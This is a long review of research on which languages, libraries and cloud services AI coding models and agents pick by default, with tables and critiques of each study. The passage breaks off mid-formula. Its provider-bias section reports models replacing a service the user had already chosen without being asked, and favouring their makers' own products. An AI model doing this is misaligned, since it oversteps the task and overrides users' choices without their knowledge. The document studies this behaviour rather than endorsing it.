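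Twist and colleagues acknowledge that professional developers rarely leave the language unspecified, and that novices do so more often. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) examined real ChatGPT conversations in which the first request named no language, and found that users often asked for a different language later. Users who don't know which language to ask for will probably keep the one the model chose.

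### What models recommend and what they use

A model might use Python for a trading platform because it wrongly rates Python as the best choice. To check, Twist and colleagues asked the models to rank the best languages or libraries for each project, then compared these rankings with the code from the earlier tests.

The study measured correlation with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if every pair comes in the same order in both, −1 if every pair is reversed, and around 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was statistically significant in nine of the 40 library comparisons and none of the 40 language comparisons.

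Correlations between how models rank libraries and how often they use them overstate the models' inconsistency. All eight models ranked SQLAlchemy first for the database project and then used it almost every time, but none of those eight correlations was significant. When a model uses only one library, all the others tie for last place, which leaves little variation for the test to measure. Comparing first choices is more informative. For the web server, seven of the eight models most often used the framework they had ranked first.

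The language a model recommended first was also the one it used most in only seven of 40 cases, none of them for the trading platform or the web server. For the trading platform, seven of the eight models ranked C++ first and the eighth ranked Rust first. But when asked to write the code, seven used Python most often and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used Java.

A difference between the two requests could explain part of the gap. "Initial code" may suggest a quick sketch, and engineers sometimes sketch in Python before rewriting in C++. But the request specified low latency, and a user who receives Python can't tell that the model would have ranked C++ first.

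In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) showed 13 models pairs of solutions to the same task, first as descriptions and then as code. The models often chose one solution from the descriptions and the other from the code. These choices were about matters such as comments and complexity, not libraries or languages, so the result is only a parallel, but it suggests that the way a question presents the options can change the answer.

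In an appendix to their study, Twist and colleagues tested a remedy on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-Coder. They added one of three instructions to the request: think step by step about the language, double-check the choice before writing code, or first rank the best languages and then use the ranking. The top-ranked language was the most used in 3 of 10 cases with the original prompts and in 23 of 30 with the added instructions.

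The choice of language changed most for the trading platform, which both models had always written in Python. When they ranked languages before writing code, GPT-4o-mini used C++ in 100% of responses and Qwen-2.5-Coder in 96%. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the parallel library in Rust in 54% to 61% of responses, having never used Rust for it before. The model could therefore write the library in Rust but had not done so by default.

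Asking a model to rank languages before writing code did not always make it use its top choice. Qwen-2.5-Coder ranked C# first for the graphical application but still used Dart in at least 81% of responses. Asking for a ranking takes so little effort, though, that a developer with an open choice of language has little reason to skip it. Many newer models reason before they answer without being told to, which may have narrowed the gap between the languages they rank first and the ones they use, but that needs testing.

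### Languages in 2026

A limited search found no repeat of these library tests on 2026 models, so the figures for Flask and pandas may not describe current systems. Newer evidence on languages comes from a different kind of task. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave nine newer models a working program and its documentation, without the source code or internet access. Acting as coding agents, the models had to write a program that behaved the same way, in any language they chose. Each model attempted 200 open-source programs, for a total of 1,800 runs.

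*SpecFirst* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, lists the languages of the original programs. The table compares them with the agents' choices.

| Language | Original programs (*SpecFirst*) | Agents' versions (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Rust | 53.5% | 25% |
| Go | 23% | 20% |
| C or C++ | 22.5% | 13% |
| Python | 0% | 36% |
| Shell | 0% | 6% |

Python is still the most common choice, even though none of the original programs is written mainly in it. The older models never used Rust for their five projects, but it now accounts for a quarter of the runs. The tasks partly explain this increase, since more than half of the original programs are in Rust and a model may recognise a well-known program and remember its language.

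The average also hides large differences between models. GPT 5.4 wrote 79% of its programs in Python, Gemini 3.1 Pro 56% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 14%. Generalisations about which language AI models use most are therefore much less useful here than for the eight older models, nearly all of which used Python most.

In a second round, Yang and colleagues barred the models from using the original program's language. Python's share rose to 51%, and the scores of the three GPT models improved by 4.2% while those of the two Claude Opus models fell. The researchers suggest that models may not reliably identify which language suits a task and their own abilities. GPT 5.4's results are weak evidence for this, because it already used Python in 79% of runs. The ban would have forced a change in at most 21%, and some of its improvement may be chance.

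Rust is also far more common in new GitHub projects, where coding agents are widespread, than in older ones, according to *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026). The study could not determine whether the agents or their users chose Rust. Rust's strict automatic checks give an agent detailed feedback on its mistakes, which the study offers as a practical reason to choose it.

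### Why Python?

Twist and colleagues doubt that Python's general popularity is enough to explain why models default to it. Python became the language with the most contributors on GitHub only in 2024, so an even sample of GitHub's code should contain a more balanced mix of languages than the models' answers, which are 90% to 97% Python. They suspect that companies either add extra Python to the training data or encourage its use in post-training.

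Of the two explanations, only the post-training one is an alternative to training frequency. If a company adds extra Python to the training data, Python's frequency goes up, so frequency could still be the cause even though it no longer reflects popularity on GitHub.

The argument also assumes that a model's answers should contain the same mix of languages as its training data. But a low temperature and post-training can both increase the share of a language that is already ahead, and Python may be much more common after requests like those in the test than in code overall. A model trained on an even sample of GitHub might therefore default strongly to Python, even if Python received no special treatment.

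The *ProgramBench* results fit the suspicion that companies' own decisions matter. Yang and colleagues saw models make very different choices on the same tasks, which they attribute to the composition of the training data and to instruction tuning, a form of post-training. If every company trained on a similar sample of public code and did nothing else, a range from 14% to 79% in Python use would be surprising. But neither research team could inspect the commercial models' training data, so both explanations remain untested.

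Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, looked for this preference in the internal activations of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Given neutral requests, these models also defaulted to Python and NumPy. The researchers averaged the activations for requests for one tool, did the same for its rival, and took the difference. When they added this difference to the activations as the model wrote code, the code shifted towards the chosen tool, sometimes even when the prompt asked for the other one.

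Common tools were generally easier to bring out this way than rare ones such as Boost, a collection of C++ libraries. This would be expected if models learn common tools more thoroughly. However, Rahman and colleagues did not count how often each tool appeared in the training data, and a preference from post-training could produce a similar pattern.

### The difficulty of measuring fit

Most of these results concern whether models favour certain tools. To show that models favour a tool even when another fits the task better, researchers need a way to judge fit, and each available method has a weakness.

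A reference solution is one of several good answers. If a program correctly calculates an average with NumPy where the reference uses plain Python, the extra dependency may be unnecessary, but it is hardly a serious mistake. GitHub stars measure interest in a library, so they cannot establish that Polars would have suited a particular task better than pandas, or FastAPI better than Flask.

The models' own rankings are a better standard, because a model that ranks C++ first and then writes Python contradicts its own ranking. This makes the language experiment the study's strongest evidence that models overlook a better fit. The evidence is not conclusive, since the rankings may only repeat what people commonly write about trading platforms. That common opinion does have good engineering reasons behind it, because Python is slower than C++ and handles parallel work less well.

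*WebCompass* (2026) tested four models on 180 web tasks, comparing their results with the frameworks React and Vue and with no framework. All four models scored highest without a framework when they created or edited pages, and scores were usually lowest with Vue. A test of small tasks is unlikely to capture the main benefit of frameworks, which is helping people organise and maintain large applications over time, so these scores alone don't show that a model is wrong to choose React.

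For larger applications, the framework may make little difference to whether the result works. In *VISTA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 build complete web applications from designs, sometimes with a required framework and sometimes with a free choice. The applications were scored from 0 to 1 on the placement and behaviour of buttons and other controls. The estimated effect on this score was at most 0.023, too small to distinguish from zero. The models followed the requirement in 88.3% of runs, so the result is not simply due to their ignoring it. The score does not cover speed or maintenance.

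The model's skill also affects the result. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) proposes that developers choosing a library consider how well AI systems handle it. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (Gu et al., 2026) reports higher success rates for mainstream languages than for niche ones.

For the strongest agents, the choice of language may now affect cost more than success. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), agents produced a working chess engine in all 17 languages tried, but cost and effort rose sharply for the more exotic ones. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, compared Python, Java, Rust and OCaml on problems of similar difficulty and found that the amount of text agents had to process and write, which determines the bill, varied widely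 between languages.

Whether a model's familiarity with a language makes that language a better fit depends on the requirements. It does if a company wants software that an AI system can write and maintain cheaply, but it is no reason to choose Python for a company that wants the fastest possible trading platform. Few of the test requests specify which of these matters to the user.

They also leave out the existing code that new software has to work with. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested four current coding agents on small design choices, such as whether to wrap the data that a program returns. In projects with no relevant examples, all four made the same default choices. When the existing code consistently did the opposite, they followed it in 359 of 360 runs. These choices were about coding conventions, and library choices may be different, but a preference that appears when there is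 no existing code may have little influence in an established project. Twist and colleagues also point to early evidence that coding agents use a wider range of libraries on real projects.

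## Which tools coding agents choose inside a project

Most of the evidence on which tools coding agents choose when the user doesn't specify one comes from Amplifying, a company that studies coding agents and sells private benchmarks to developer tool makers.

### Claude Code in four new projects

Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 100 short prompts that named no tools, such as "how do i deploy this?" and "i need a database, what should i use". The prompts covered 20 categories, with five wordings for each. The agent answered them inside four starter projects: a Next.js web application, a Python data service, a React application that runs only in the browser, and a command-line program. Some categories did not apply to some projects, which left 270 combinations of prompt and project. Three Claude models answered each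 combination three times, producing 2,430 responses. The researchers restored the project to its original state after every prompt.

A separate copy of Claude Code then identified a main recommendation in 2,073 of the responses. GitHub Actions, a service that automatically tests and builds code, received 94% of the picks in its category. The payment service Stripe received 91% in its category, and the database PostgreSQL received 58% in its own. All three are widely used, so a preference for popular tools would produce these results.

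Claude Code rarely chose some other well-known tools. It never made Redux, a long-established library for managing the data behind a web page, its primary pick, though it mentioned Redux 23 times and offered it as a second choice twice. Jest, an older library for testing JavaScript, received 4% of testing picks, compared with 59% for the newer Vitest. Claude Code never picked Express, an established framework for JavaScript servers, as its first or second choice.

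Claude Code's most common choice was to write the feature itself, which it did in 252 cases (12%). For example, when a prompt asked for feature flags, which let a company switch a feature on for some users and off for others, Claude Code usually wrote a small system around a configuration file instead of using a service such as LaunchDarkly. The 252 cases come from 12 categories, but custom code was the most common choice in only three: feature flags, authentication and real-time updates. Ong's *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* describes custom code as the top pick in all 12, but the study's tables contradict this.

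Claude Code asked a clarifying question and recommended nothing in 136 responses, or about 6%, which is a low rate given how little detail the prompts contained.

The percentages are less precise than might be expected from the number of responses. Ong and Vikati checked 50 of the extracted picks by hand and found about 85% correct. In a check of 50 custom-code cases, about 80% were genuine. One sample response recommends PostgreSQL together with a library called Drizzle, but the extraction recorded only Drizzle. Repeated runs of the same prompt also add less information than new prompts would. The 94% for GitHub Actions comes from 162 answers to only five prompt wordings in four projects.

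All four projects were new and used only JavaScript, TypeScript or Python, so the results may not hold for a ten-year-old Java system. Amplifying has a commercial reason to present agents' picks as important, although it has published the raw responses for others to check.

### More custom code from newer models

Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* (July 2026) repeats the prompts with two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Of Fable 5's 810 responses, 761 contained an identifiable pick. Custom code made up 21.4% of those picks, compared with 11% for Sonnet 4.5, the most conventional of the earlier models. The table shows each model's share of custom code, overall and in the six categories that Amplifying reports. Caching means storing recent results so that a program does not have to fetch or calculate them again.

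| Category | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All picks | 11% | 11.8% | 13.7% | 20.5% | 21.4% |
| Caching | 0% | 27% | 33% | 46% | 57% |
| Error tracking and logging | 12% | 24% | 32% | 35% | 42% |
| Forms and validation | 18% | 15% | 27% | 59% | 48% |
| Authentication | 52% | 50% | 42% | 50% | 64% |
| Email | 32% | 15% | 17% | 32% | 34% |
| Feature flags | 66% | 64% | 78% | 75% | 71% |

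Amplifying writes that the increase holds category by category. It is clear in caching, error tracking and forms, though less steady in forms. But for email, Fable 5 is at about the same level as Sonnet 4.5, and feature flags show no steady trend.

According to Amplifying, the training data of the three older models ends in August 2025 and that of the two newer ones in January 2026. Because the newer models' overall figures almost matched each other, Amplifying concludes that building more is a property of the model generation. However, it tested the older models in February and the newer ones months later. If Anthropic changed Claude Code in the meantime, for example by rewriting its system prompt, the change would have affected both newer models, and the results cannot distinguish its effect from that of a change in the models.

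### What popularity leaves unexplained

Fable 5's choices only partly fit the simple explanation that an agent picks whichever tool appears most often in its training data. Fable 5 chose GitHub Actions and Stripe every time in their categories, which fits, but its treatment of the established tools below is harder to explain this way. The "named" column is the share of answers in which Fable 5 mentioned the tool or offered it as an alternative without choosing it.

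| Established tool | Purpose | Picked | Named | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SendGrid | Sending email | 0% | 55% | Resend (52%) |
| MUI | Interface components | 0% | 62% | shadcn/ui (52%) |
| LaunchDarkly | Feature flags | 0% | 38% | Custom code (71%) |
| Redis | Caching | 21% | 75% | Custom code (57%) |
| Jest | Testing | 0% | 12% | Vitest (59%) |
| Redux | Managing a page's data | 0% | 0% | TanStack Query (53%) |

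Fable 5 mentioned Redis in 96% of its caching answers, so it had clearly learned to associate Redis with caching. It still wrote its own cache more than half the time. By contrast, Fable 5 did not mention Redux at all.

Popularity could still explain the model's choices if we count only mentions in text similar to its answer. Redux may be common in old code, for example, while people advising on new projects recommend something else. But without counts from the training data, this explanation can fit almost any result, because someone can always say that the tool the model picked must have been common in the relevant text.

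Amplifying also compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 248 prompts both had answered, using each model's most common pick. In 95% of cases, the two agreed on whether to write custom code or use an existing tool, but they agreed on the exact tool in only 80%. When asked for a feature flag service, Fable 5 recommended PostHog in all nine answers. Opus 4.8 recommended PostHog five times, LaunchDarkly three times and Statsig once. Amplifying infers that training data does not fix a model's preference between brands.

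The difference between 95% and 80% is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because agreement is more likely on a question with two possible answers than on one with many. Two models that each wrote custom code in a random fifth of cases would agree on whether to build or buy about 68% of the time. A model's picks also vary between runs. In *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose* (Ong and Vikati, 2026), two identical runs of Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same top pick 79% of the time, although on different questions from those behind the 95% and 80% figures. Using each model's most common pick removes some of this randomness, but probably not all.

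The comparison shows that a cutoff date alone does not determine which brand a model chooses. How often a brand appears in the training data could still matter, because two models with the same cutoff date may have learned from different mixtures of text.

### Recency, accounts, post-training and fit

Ong and Vikati attribute the neglect of older tools to newer models learning from newer text, in which people discuss newer tools. Their main example is Prisma and Drizzle, two libraries that help JavaScript programs work with a database. Prisma dates from 2019 and Drizzle from 2022. Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma in 79% of its answers, Opus 4.5 in 40%, and Opus 4.6 in none; they chose Drizzle in the rest. Fable 5 later chose Drizzle over Prisma by 13 to 1. Each model gave at most 15 answers, but a shift this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

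The July edition lists the same August 2025 cutoff for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so later data cannot explain how Prisma fell from 79% to nothing across those three models. Opus 4.8, whose data is five months newer, still used Prisma on some prompts. Anthropic may have changed the mixture of training text or the post-training, but the study cannot show which.

Amplifying also suggests that Fable 5 favors lean tools, such as Drizzle over Prisma and a forty-line cache over Redis. This would explain its preference for both newer libraries and custom code. But Amplifying attributes PostHog's success to the opposite quality, its bundling of feature flags with analytics and session recordings. Explaining some choices by leanness and others by bundling, after the results are known, could account for nearly any result.

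The evidence that project context affects tool choice is stronger. In 13 of the 20 categories, Fable 5's most common pick changed with the project. Some of these changes are trivial, because a Python project cannot use a JavaScript testing library. Others reflect how the software will run. Fable 5 chose the email service Resend in 86% of its answers for the Next.js application, which would probably run on a platform that cannot hold an email connection open. It wrote custom email code in 60% of its answers for the Python service, which can send its own mail. A single ranking of tools by popularity could not produce this pattern, although a model could have learned it from text about each kind of project.

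Sign-up requirements may also affect which tools agents choose. In one response, Fable 5 wrote its own authentication instead of using Supabase, a hosted database with built-in sign-in and storage, explaining that "Supabase needs an account and API keys only you can create". Amplifying concludes that the sign-up requirement was the only reason Supabase wasn't chosen. But a model's stated reason is weak evidence of the cause, and Stripe also requires an account and a secret key. An account may be an obstacle only when the agent can write a passable substitute, which is much easier for a sign-in page than for card payments. Researchers could test this by giving the agent working Supabase keys in half the runs.

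Post-training that rewards working code could also favour custom code. A hand-written cache runs immediately on a test machine, but a hosted service fails there unless someone has created an account. This would fit the rise in custom code, but no direct evidence supports it yet.

Ong instead calls training data the biggest driver, partly because rewording a request left the top pick unchanged about 76% of the time. That figure does not distinguish between the explanations, because the pick would be just as stable if the agent had learned it in post-training or if the tool simply suited the project.

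Many of the picks may have been good ones. The test projects were starters with no users, and Fable 5's stated reason for keeping a cache in the program's own memory was that this suits an application that runs as a single process. For all 16 caches it wrote by hand, it listed Redis as the replacement if the application grew. Across all categories, it listed a product to switch to later for 53 of its 163 custom solutions, as an experienced engineer might well do.

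Fable 5 wrote authentication from scratch in 64% of its answers, which is more worrying because mistakes there can expose users' accounts. Amplifying advises developers to take a second look at those cases. In its studies of tool picks, Amplifying did not ask experts which tool suited each task best, so the studies can't show that Claude Code passed over a better one. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they cannot separate a tool's quality from its frequency in the training data.

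### Codex, and the same questions in Chinese

Comparing Claude Code with another company's agent helps test whether these habits come only from Anthropic's training. In *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, Ong (2026) gave 60 prompts to Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and to OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3. The prompts covered 12 categories and five projects, including one in Go and one in Ruby. Together, the agents gave 1,470 responses, and Ong reviewed every extracted pick by hand.

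The two agents had the same most common answer in seven categories. In six of those it was custom code, and in the other, collecting logs, it was Grafana. Claude Code wrote custom code in 33% of cases and Codex in 28%, so the tendency is not limited to Anthropic's agent. Codex wrote less custom code even though it ran without network access, which might have pushed it towards writing more. In at least one response, it reported that it could not download packages.

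Opus 4.6's 33% rate of custom code is more than double its 13.7% rate in February. The later study used different categories and counted a response as custom code whenever the agent wrote a working implementation, even if the text mentioned a product. Rates of custom code are therefore comparable only when the prompts and rules are the same.

The agents differed most on products that their makers own. Codex chose Statsig, a feature flag service that OpenAI had bought, in 20 of 75 answers, and Claude Code never did. Claude Code chose Bun, a JavaScript runtime that Anthropic had bought, in 19 of 30 answers, and Codex in 4. Ong warns that the amount of documentation or the training data could produce the same gaps.

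The timing gives some reason for caution about linking the model's choice of Bun to Anthropic's purchase of it. *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026), a slide version of Amplifying's study, dates the purchase to December 2025, four months after Opus 4.6's training data ends. The model could hardly have learned about the purchase from that data, although Anthropic could have influenced the model in other ways.

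In the July study of Chinese models, Ong and Vikati asked Claude Sonnet 5, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 the same 60 questions in English and in Chinese, and collected 1,860 responses. Each model ran in its own maker's agent. In English, each pair of models agreed on the top pick for 59% to 63% of prompts, and all three models mostly chose Western products.

In Chinese, the share of answers recommending at least one vendor that mainly serves China rose from 1% to 24% for Sonnet 5, from 1% to 33% for Kimi K3, and from 3% to 49% for GLM-5.2. Each model's training was the same for both versions, so a fixed ranking of tools inside the model cannot explain the difference. Chinese text presumably mentions Chinese vendors more often, which would shift the odds as the Bayes formula describes. Fit could also matter, since developers in China have trouble reaching or paying for some foreign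 services.

The differences between categories slightly favour fit as the explanation. Chinese vendors received more than half of the picks for text messaging, where the answers often cited such obstacles, but none for search. If the language of the question made Chinese brands more likely in general, some should have been picked for search too. However, they may be absent there because Chinese search products are less widely discussed.

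Claude Code recommended Anthropic in all 60 answers about which company's AI model to build on, regardless of the language of the question. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 never made their own makers a main pick in English, but did so in about half of their answers in Chinese. Claude Code's system prompt could explain some of its consistency, because each model ran with whatever instructions its maker supplies.

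The latest studies Amplifying (2026) had published by October cover OpenAI's agent Dots and Meta's agent Muse. Dots published applications on OpenAI's own platform by default, while Muse built on four different combinations of tools.

### Agents in existing projects

Amplifying asks agents to choose tools, while *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) looked at what agents do in ordinary work. A pull request is a proposed code change that other people can review before accepting it. The study examined 26,760 pull requests by five agents, including Claude Code and Codex, in 1,832 GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. The data runs to November 2025.

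They searched the new lines of code for import statements, which make a library available in a file, and for additions to the project's list of dependencies, the outside packages it needs. A library that comes with the language counts as an import but never as a new dependency.

| Language | Pull requests | Import any library | Add a dependency | Distinct external libraries imported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
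| TypeScript and JavaScript | 7,480 | 40.0% | 0.1% | 2,495 |
| Python | 7,190 | 37.8% | 2.8% | 948 |
| Go | 10,107 | 12.6% | 0.2% | 314 |
| C# | 1,983 | 45.5% | 6.1% | 231 |
| All | 26,760 | 29.5% | 1.3% | 3,988 |

Twist and Zhang contrast the 3,988 libraries with the narrow range that models used for small, self-contained tasks. They suggest that project context and greater autonomy encourage agents to use more libraries. A simpler explanation is that the 1,832 projects already used different libraries, which the agents did not choose. For example, an agent adding a file to a React application would import React because the application is already built with it.

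The most common imports support this reading. CrewAI, a framework for building AI agents, appears in 264 Python pull requests, more than twice as many as NumPy. A few busy projects that depend on CrewAI could produce that count, which can hardly reflect its popularity among Python programmers.

New dependencies are better evidence of an agent's own choices. The agents added 1,119 different packages in 2,128 additions, so they did not always fall back on a short list. But Twist and Zhang note that much of this variety comes from a few pull requests that set up entire new projects. The most common additions in Python were familiar packages. Of the 200 pull requests that added anything, 24 added Requests, 21 added NumPy and 18 added pandas. Some users may have asked for these packages by name, but this cannot be determined from the code.

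The 1.3% figure may be too low. Only nine of the 7,480 TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests added a dependency, which is surprising for languages whose developers rely on many small packages. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) studied the same collection in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* and counted 53,277 dependency changes in 33,596 agent pull requests. They classed 45% of the changes, or about 24,000, as additions, which is 11 times Twist and Zhang's total.

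Singla and colleagues covered seven package ecosystems instead of four languages, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The two teams used different programs to read the files, and one program may have missed or overcounted additions. Singla and colleagues do not report how many pull requests the additions came from, and a few very large pull requests could contain most of them, so their count cannot replace the 1.3%.

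The data from Singla and colleagues does support the view that agents are cautious about dependencies. Agents made an average of 1.6 dependency changes per pull request, while people made 9.6. But people may have been working on different kinds of tasks, and the researchers had no information about that.

### Why new and existing projects differ

Every prompt in the Amplifying studies asks for something that the project lacks, so the agent almost always has to choose a tool. Most work on an established project requires no such choice. A team picks a payment service once and may then change the code around it hundreds of times. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) analysed 9,428 agent pull requests in popular Python projects and found that people use agents mostly for repetitive, well-structured tasks. Few of those tasks would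 require a new library.

Agents also receive instructions to follow what is already in the project. Ong quotes Claude Code's system prompt, which includes instructions to "use existing libraries and utilities, and follow existing patterns" and never to assume that a library is available, however well known it is. In an established project, such instructions usually determine which tools the agent chooses. A new project has few patterns to follow, so the model's defaults have more influence, as they did in the coding-convention experiment in *Precedent or Intent?*.

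Practical obstacles may add to the difference. Twist and Zhang note that agents often struggle to install packages and resolve conflicts between them, which could make them avoid new dependencies. Popular open-source projects also have maintainers who can reject an unwanted package. In C#, reviewers accepted 47% of the pull requests that added a dependency, compared with 58% overall.

Agents may have considerable influence on which tools people use even though they rarely add new ones. A database that an agent installs on the first day can shape hundreds of later pull requests, none of which will count as a new choice. Agents probably have the most influence when they start the project and the user has no strong opinion about tools. To measure this influence, researchers would need to follow projects from the start and record who chose each tool.

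Lulla and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, write that no controlled experiment has yet examined what governs these choices in coding agents. They have registered a plan to run one with Claude Code and Codex. Each session will start from a partly written program, such as a web server or a message broker, with no leftover packages installed. Depending on the session, a file in the project will tell the agent to prefer existing libraries, tell it to prefer custom code, or give no preference.

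The experiment should show whether a written instruction can override an agent's default. It will not separate the effect of the model from that of the agent software, because each agent will run with its own company's model. It also will not vary which libraries the project already uses, so the effect of existing code on library choice will need a separate test.

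## Preference for particular cloud providers and for the model maker's own services

Cloud services are usually harder to replace than libraries. They cost money to run, and code written for one company's service often won't work with another's. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) examined code written by models for provider bias, a systematic preference for one company's services when the user has named none, and for cases where a model replaced a service the user had already chosen.

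The study grew out of one such case. A researcher on the study was writing a program to control smart-home devices by voice. It used Dragonfly, an open-source framework that worked with speech recognition software the researchers' organisation already had. Some lines were missing, so the researcher asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug the code. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google Speech Recognition. Given the same request, GPT-3.5 Turbo kept Dragonfly and added the missing lines.

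To see how common this was, the researchers wrote 17,014 prompts covering 30 scenarios, such as speech recognition, payment processing and cloud hosting. Some prompts asked for new Python code. The others supplied code that already used a service and asked for a change, such as fixing a bug or translating the program into Java. The seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, came from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o), Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash), Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), Meta (Llama 3.1 405B), Alibaba (Qwen-Plus) and DeepSeek (DeepSeek-V2.5). They gave 591,083 usable responses.

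### How concentrated the choices are

For new code, Zhang and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. The providers are sorted from least to most used:

Gini index = Σ (2i − n − 1) × xᵢ / (n × Σ xᵢ)

Here n is the number of providers, and xᵢ is the number of times the model used the provider in position i. The score is 0 if the model used every provider equally, and higher scores mean more concentration.

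Suppose a model uses five providers 2, 3, 5, 10 and 80 times. The factors (2i − n − 1) are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, so the numerator is −8 − 6 + 0 + 20 + 320 = 326. Dividing by 5 × 100 gives 0.65.

The study's median score was 0.80, compared with 0.65 in the example. The score depends partly on how many providers are counted, so the higher median doesn't necessarily mean that the study's answers were much more lopsided. Zhang and colleagues count every provider that any of the seven models used in a scenario. If the other models had used five more providers, the example's 100 answers would score 0.83.

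The index also treats equal use as the ideal. A model could score 0 only by using an obscure translation service as often as the market leader, which few developers would want. A high score therefore shows that a model's choices are concentrated, but not that they are bad.

Even so, the models relied heavily on Google for some tasks. Its services appeared in more than 78% of the speech recognition code across the seven models, and in 98.6% of DeepSeek's. The models also used Google for about 90% of translation code. Their choices were more evenly spread for file storage and authentication, where no provider appeared in more than half of the code. In the email scenario, GPT-4o's most common "provider" was SMTP, which appeared in 80% of its code. SMTP is an open standard for sending email, so a high percentage doesn't always reflect a preference for a company.

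### Azure's missing share

The models used Microsoft Azure for cloud hosting far less than its market share would predict. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 report that gives Amazon 32% of the cloud market and Azure 23%. Amazon's services appeared in just over 30% of the generated hosting code, but Azure appeared in only 2%. The models used Azure less than once for every ten times they used Amazon, whereas their market shares would predict about seven times.

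Market popularity alone therefore does not predict what models choose. Training frequency might still explain the result, because cloud market shares usually measure spending, and a bank that spends millions on Azure may never publish its code. Zhang and colleagues also point out that Microsoft's customers may often work in C#, while the test required Python. The prompt's wording may also have influenced the result, since "open-source services" is an odd way to request commercial cloud hosting.

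Amazon's close match may also depend on the task. When Amplifying asked Claude Code how to deploy its starter projects, none of the 112 usable answers gave a traditional cloud provider as the main recommendation. Claude Code always chose Vercel for the two JavaScript web applications and usually chose Railway for the Python service. Both companies specialise in simple deployment, which suits a small new project.

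### Replacing a service the user has chosen

Models sometimes switch a user's code from one provider's service to another without being asked, even when the task, such as fixing a bug, gives no obvious reason to do so. Zhang and colleagues found this in 11,582 responses, an average of 2.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it most often, at 3.9%, while DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama 3.1 did it least, at 1.4%. Switches were most common in debugging and translation into Java. When the request was to add tests or a new function, the rate was only 0.3%.

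Models replaced Microsoft's services most often (11.5% of cases) and switched to Google's most often (14.9%). But most switches did not go to a large cloud company, and the pattern of replacements did not significantly match the providers that models favoured in new code. Sometimes a model swapped a paid service for a simple Python library. In one case, GPT-4o was asked to remove unused lines from an image compression program and also removed a Google Cloud service.

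Many of these cases may therefore have more to do with rewriting code in a more familiar way than with favouring a company. The starting code could have encouraged this, since GPT-4o wrote it and the researchers did not check whether it ran. Models may be more likely to rewrite such code than a developer's working program, so the 2.0% figure may not hold for real projects.

To test whether people would object, the researchers also showed a sample of requests and altered responses to 50 people, all with at least two years of research or development experience. Participants accepted the altered code as a response to the request in 87% of the votes. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that 87% of participants did not notice the switch, but some may have noticed and not minded, and the study reports no votes on unaltered code for comparison. After the researchers pointed out the switch in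 the Dragonfly example, 66% of participants called it unnecessary and 60% thought it undermined the user's right to choose.

Developers can reduce the risk by adding an instruction. Zhang and colleagues tested several instructions on a sample of prompts, aiming for half to be prompts that had already triggered a replacement. Without an added instruction, the replacement rate in this sample was therefore about 30%, far above the usual 2%. The table gives averages across the seven models.

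| Added instruction | Responses that replaced the service |
|---|---|
| None | 29.9% |
| Use the named service | 10.0% |
| Do not change the service | 19.9% |
| Think step by step | 26.8% |
| Treat groups equally and avoid stereotypes | 41.3% |
| Be fair and objective | 43.6% |
| Answer quickly | 43.7% |

Naming the service to keep reduced replacements the most. Some of this improvement may be due to chance, because a prompt that triggered a replacement once will not always do so again. But chance of this kind cannot explain why general appeals to fairness made replacements more common. Telling a model to be fair and objective may lead it to reconsider the user's choice, though the study did not test the cause.

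Asking for five versions that used different providers was the only instruction that clearly reduced concentration in new code. It lowered the average Gini index from 0.86 to 0.76, but the user then had to pay to generate five programs and choose among them.

### Subtracting general popularity

Gemini 1.5 Flash used Google's services 2.4 times as often as Amazon's in scenarios where Google, Amazon and Microsoft all had a suitable product. Llama 3.1, which comes from Meta, also preferred Google to Amazon, so the two models' preferences could share a cause other than a bias towards the model's own maker.

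*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIBench, a benchmark designed to separate the two preferences. It measures vertical integration bias, which is how much more a model favors its maker's services than models with no tie to that company do. The name comes from economics, where a vertically integrated company owns several stages of production. Here, one company supplies both the model that writes the code and the services the code uses.

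VIBench has 20 scenarios in Python, including object storage, text translation and secret management. Several providers offer comparable services for each. The researchers tested ten models tied to Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba, and three controls without such a tie: DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.1 Fast. For a model m, the estimate is:

VIB(m) = Σ w(s) × [p(m, s) − p(c, s)]

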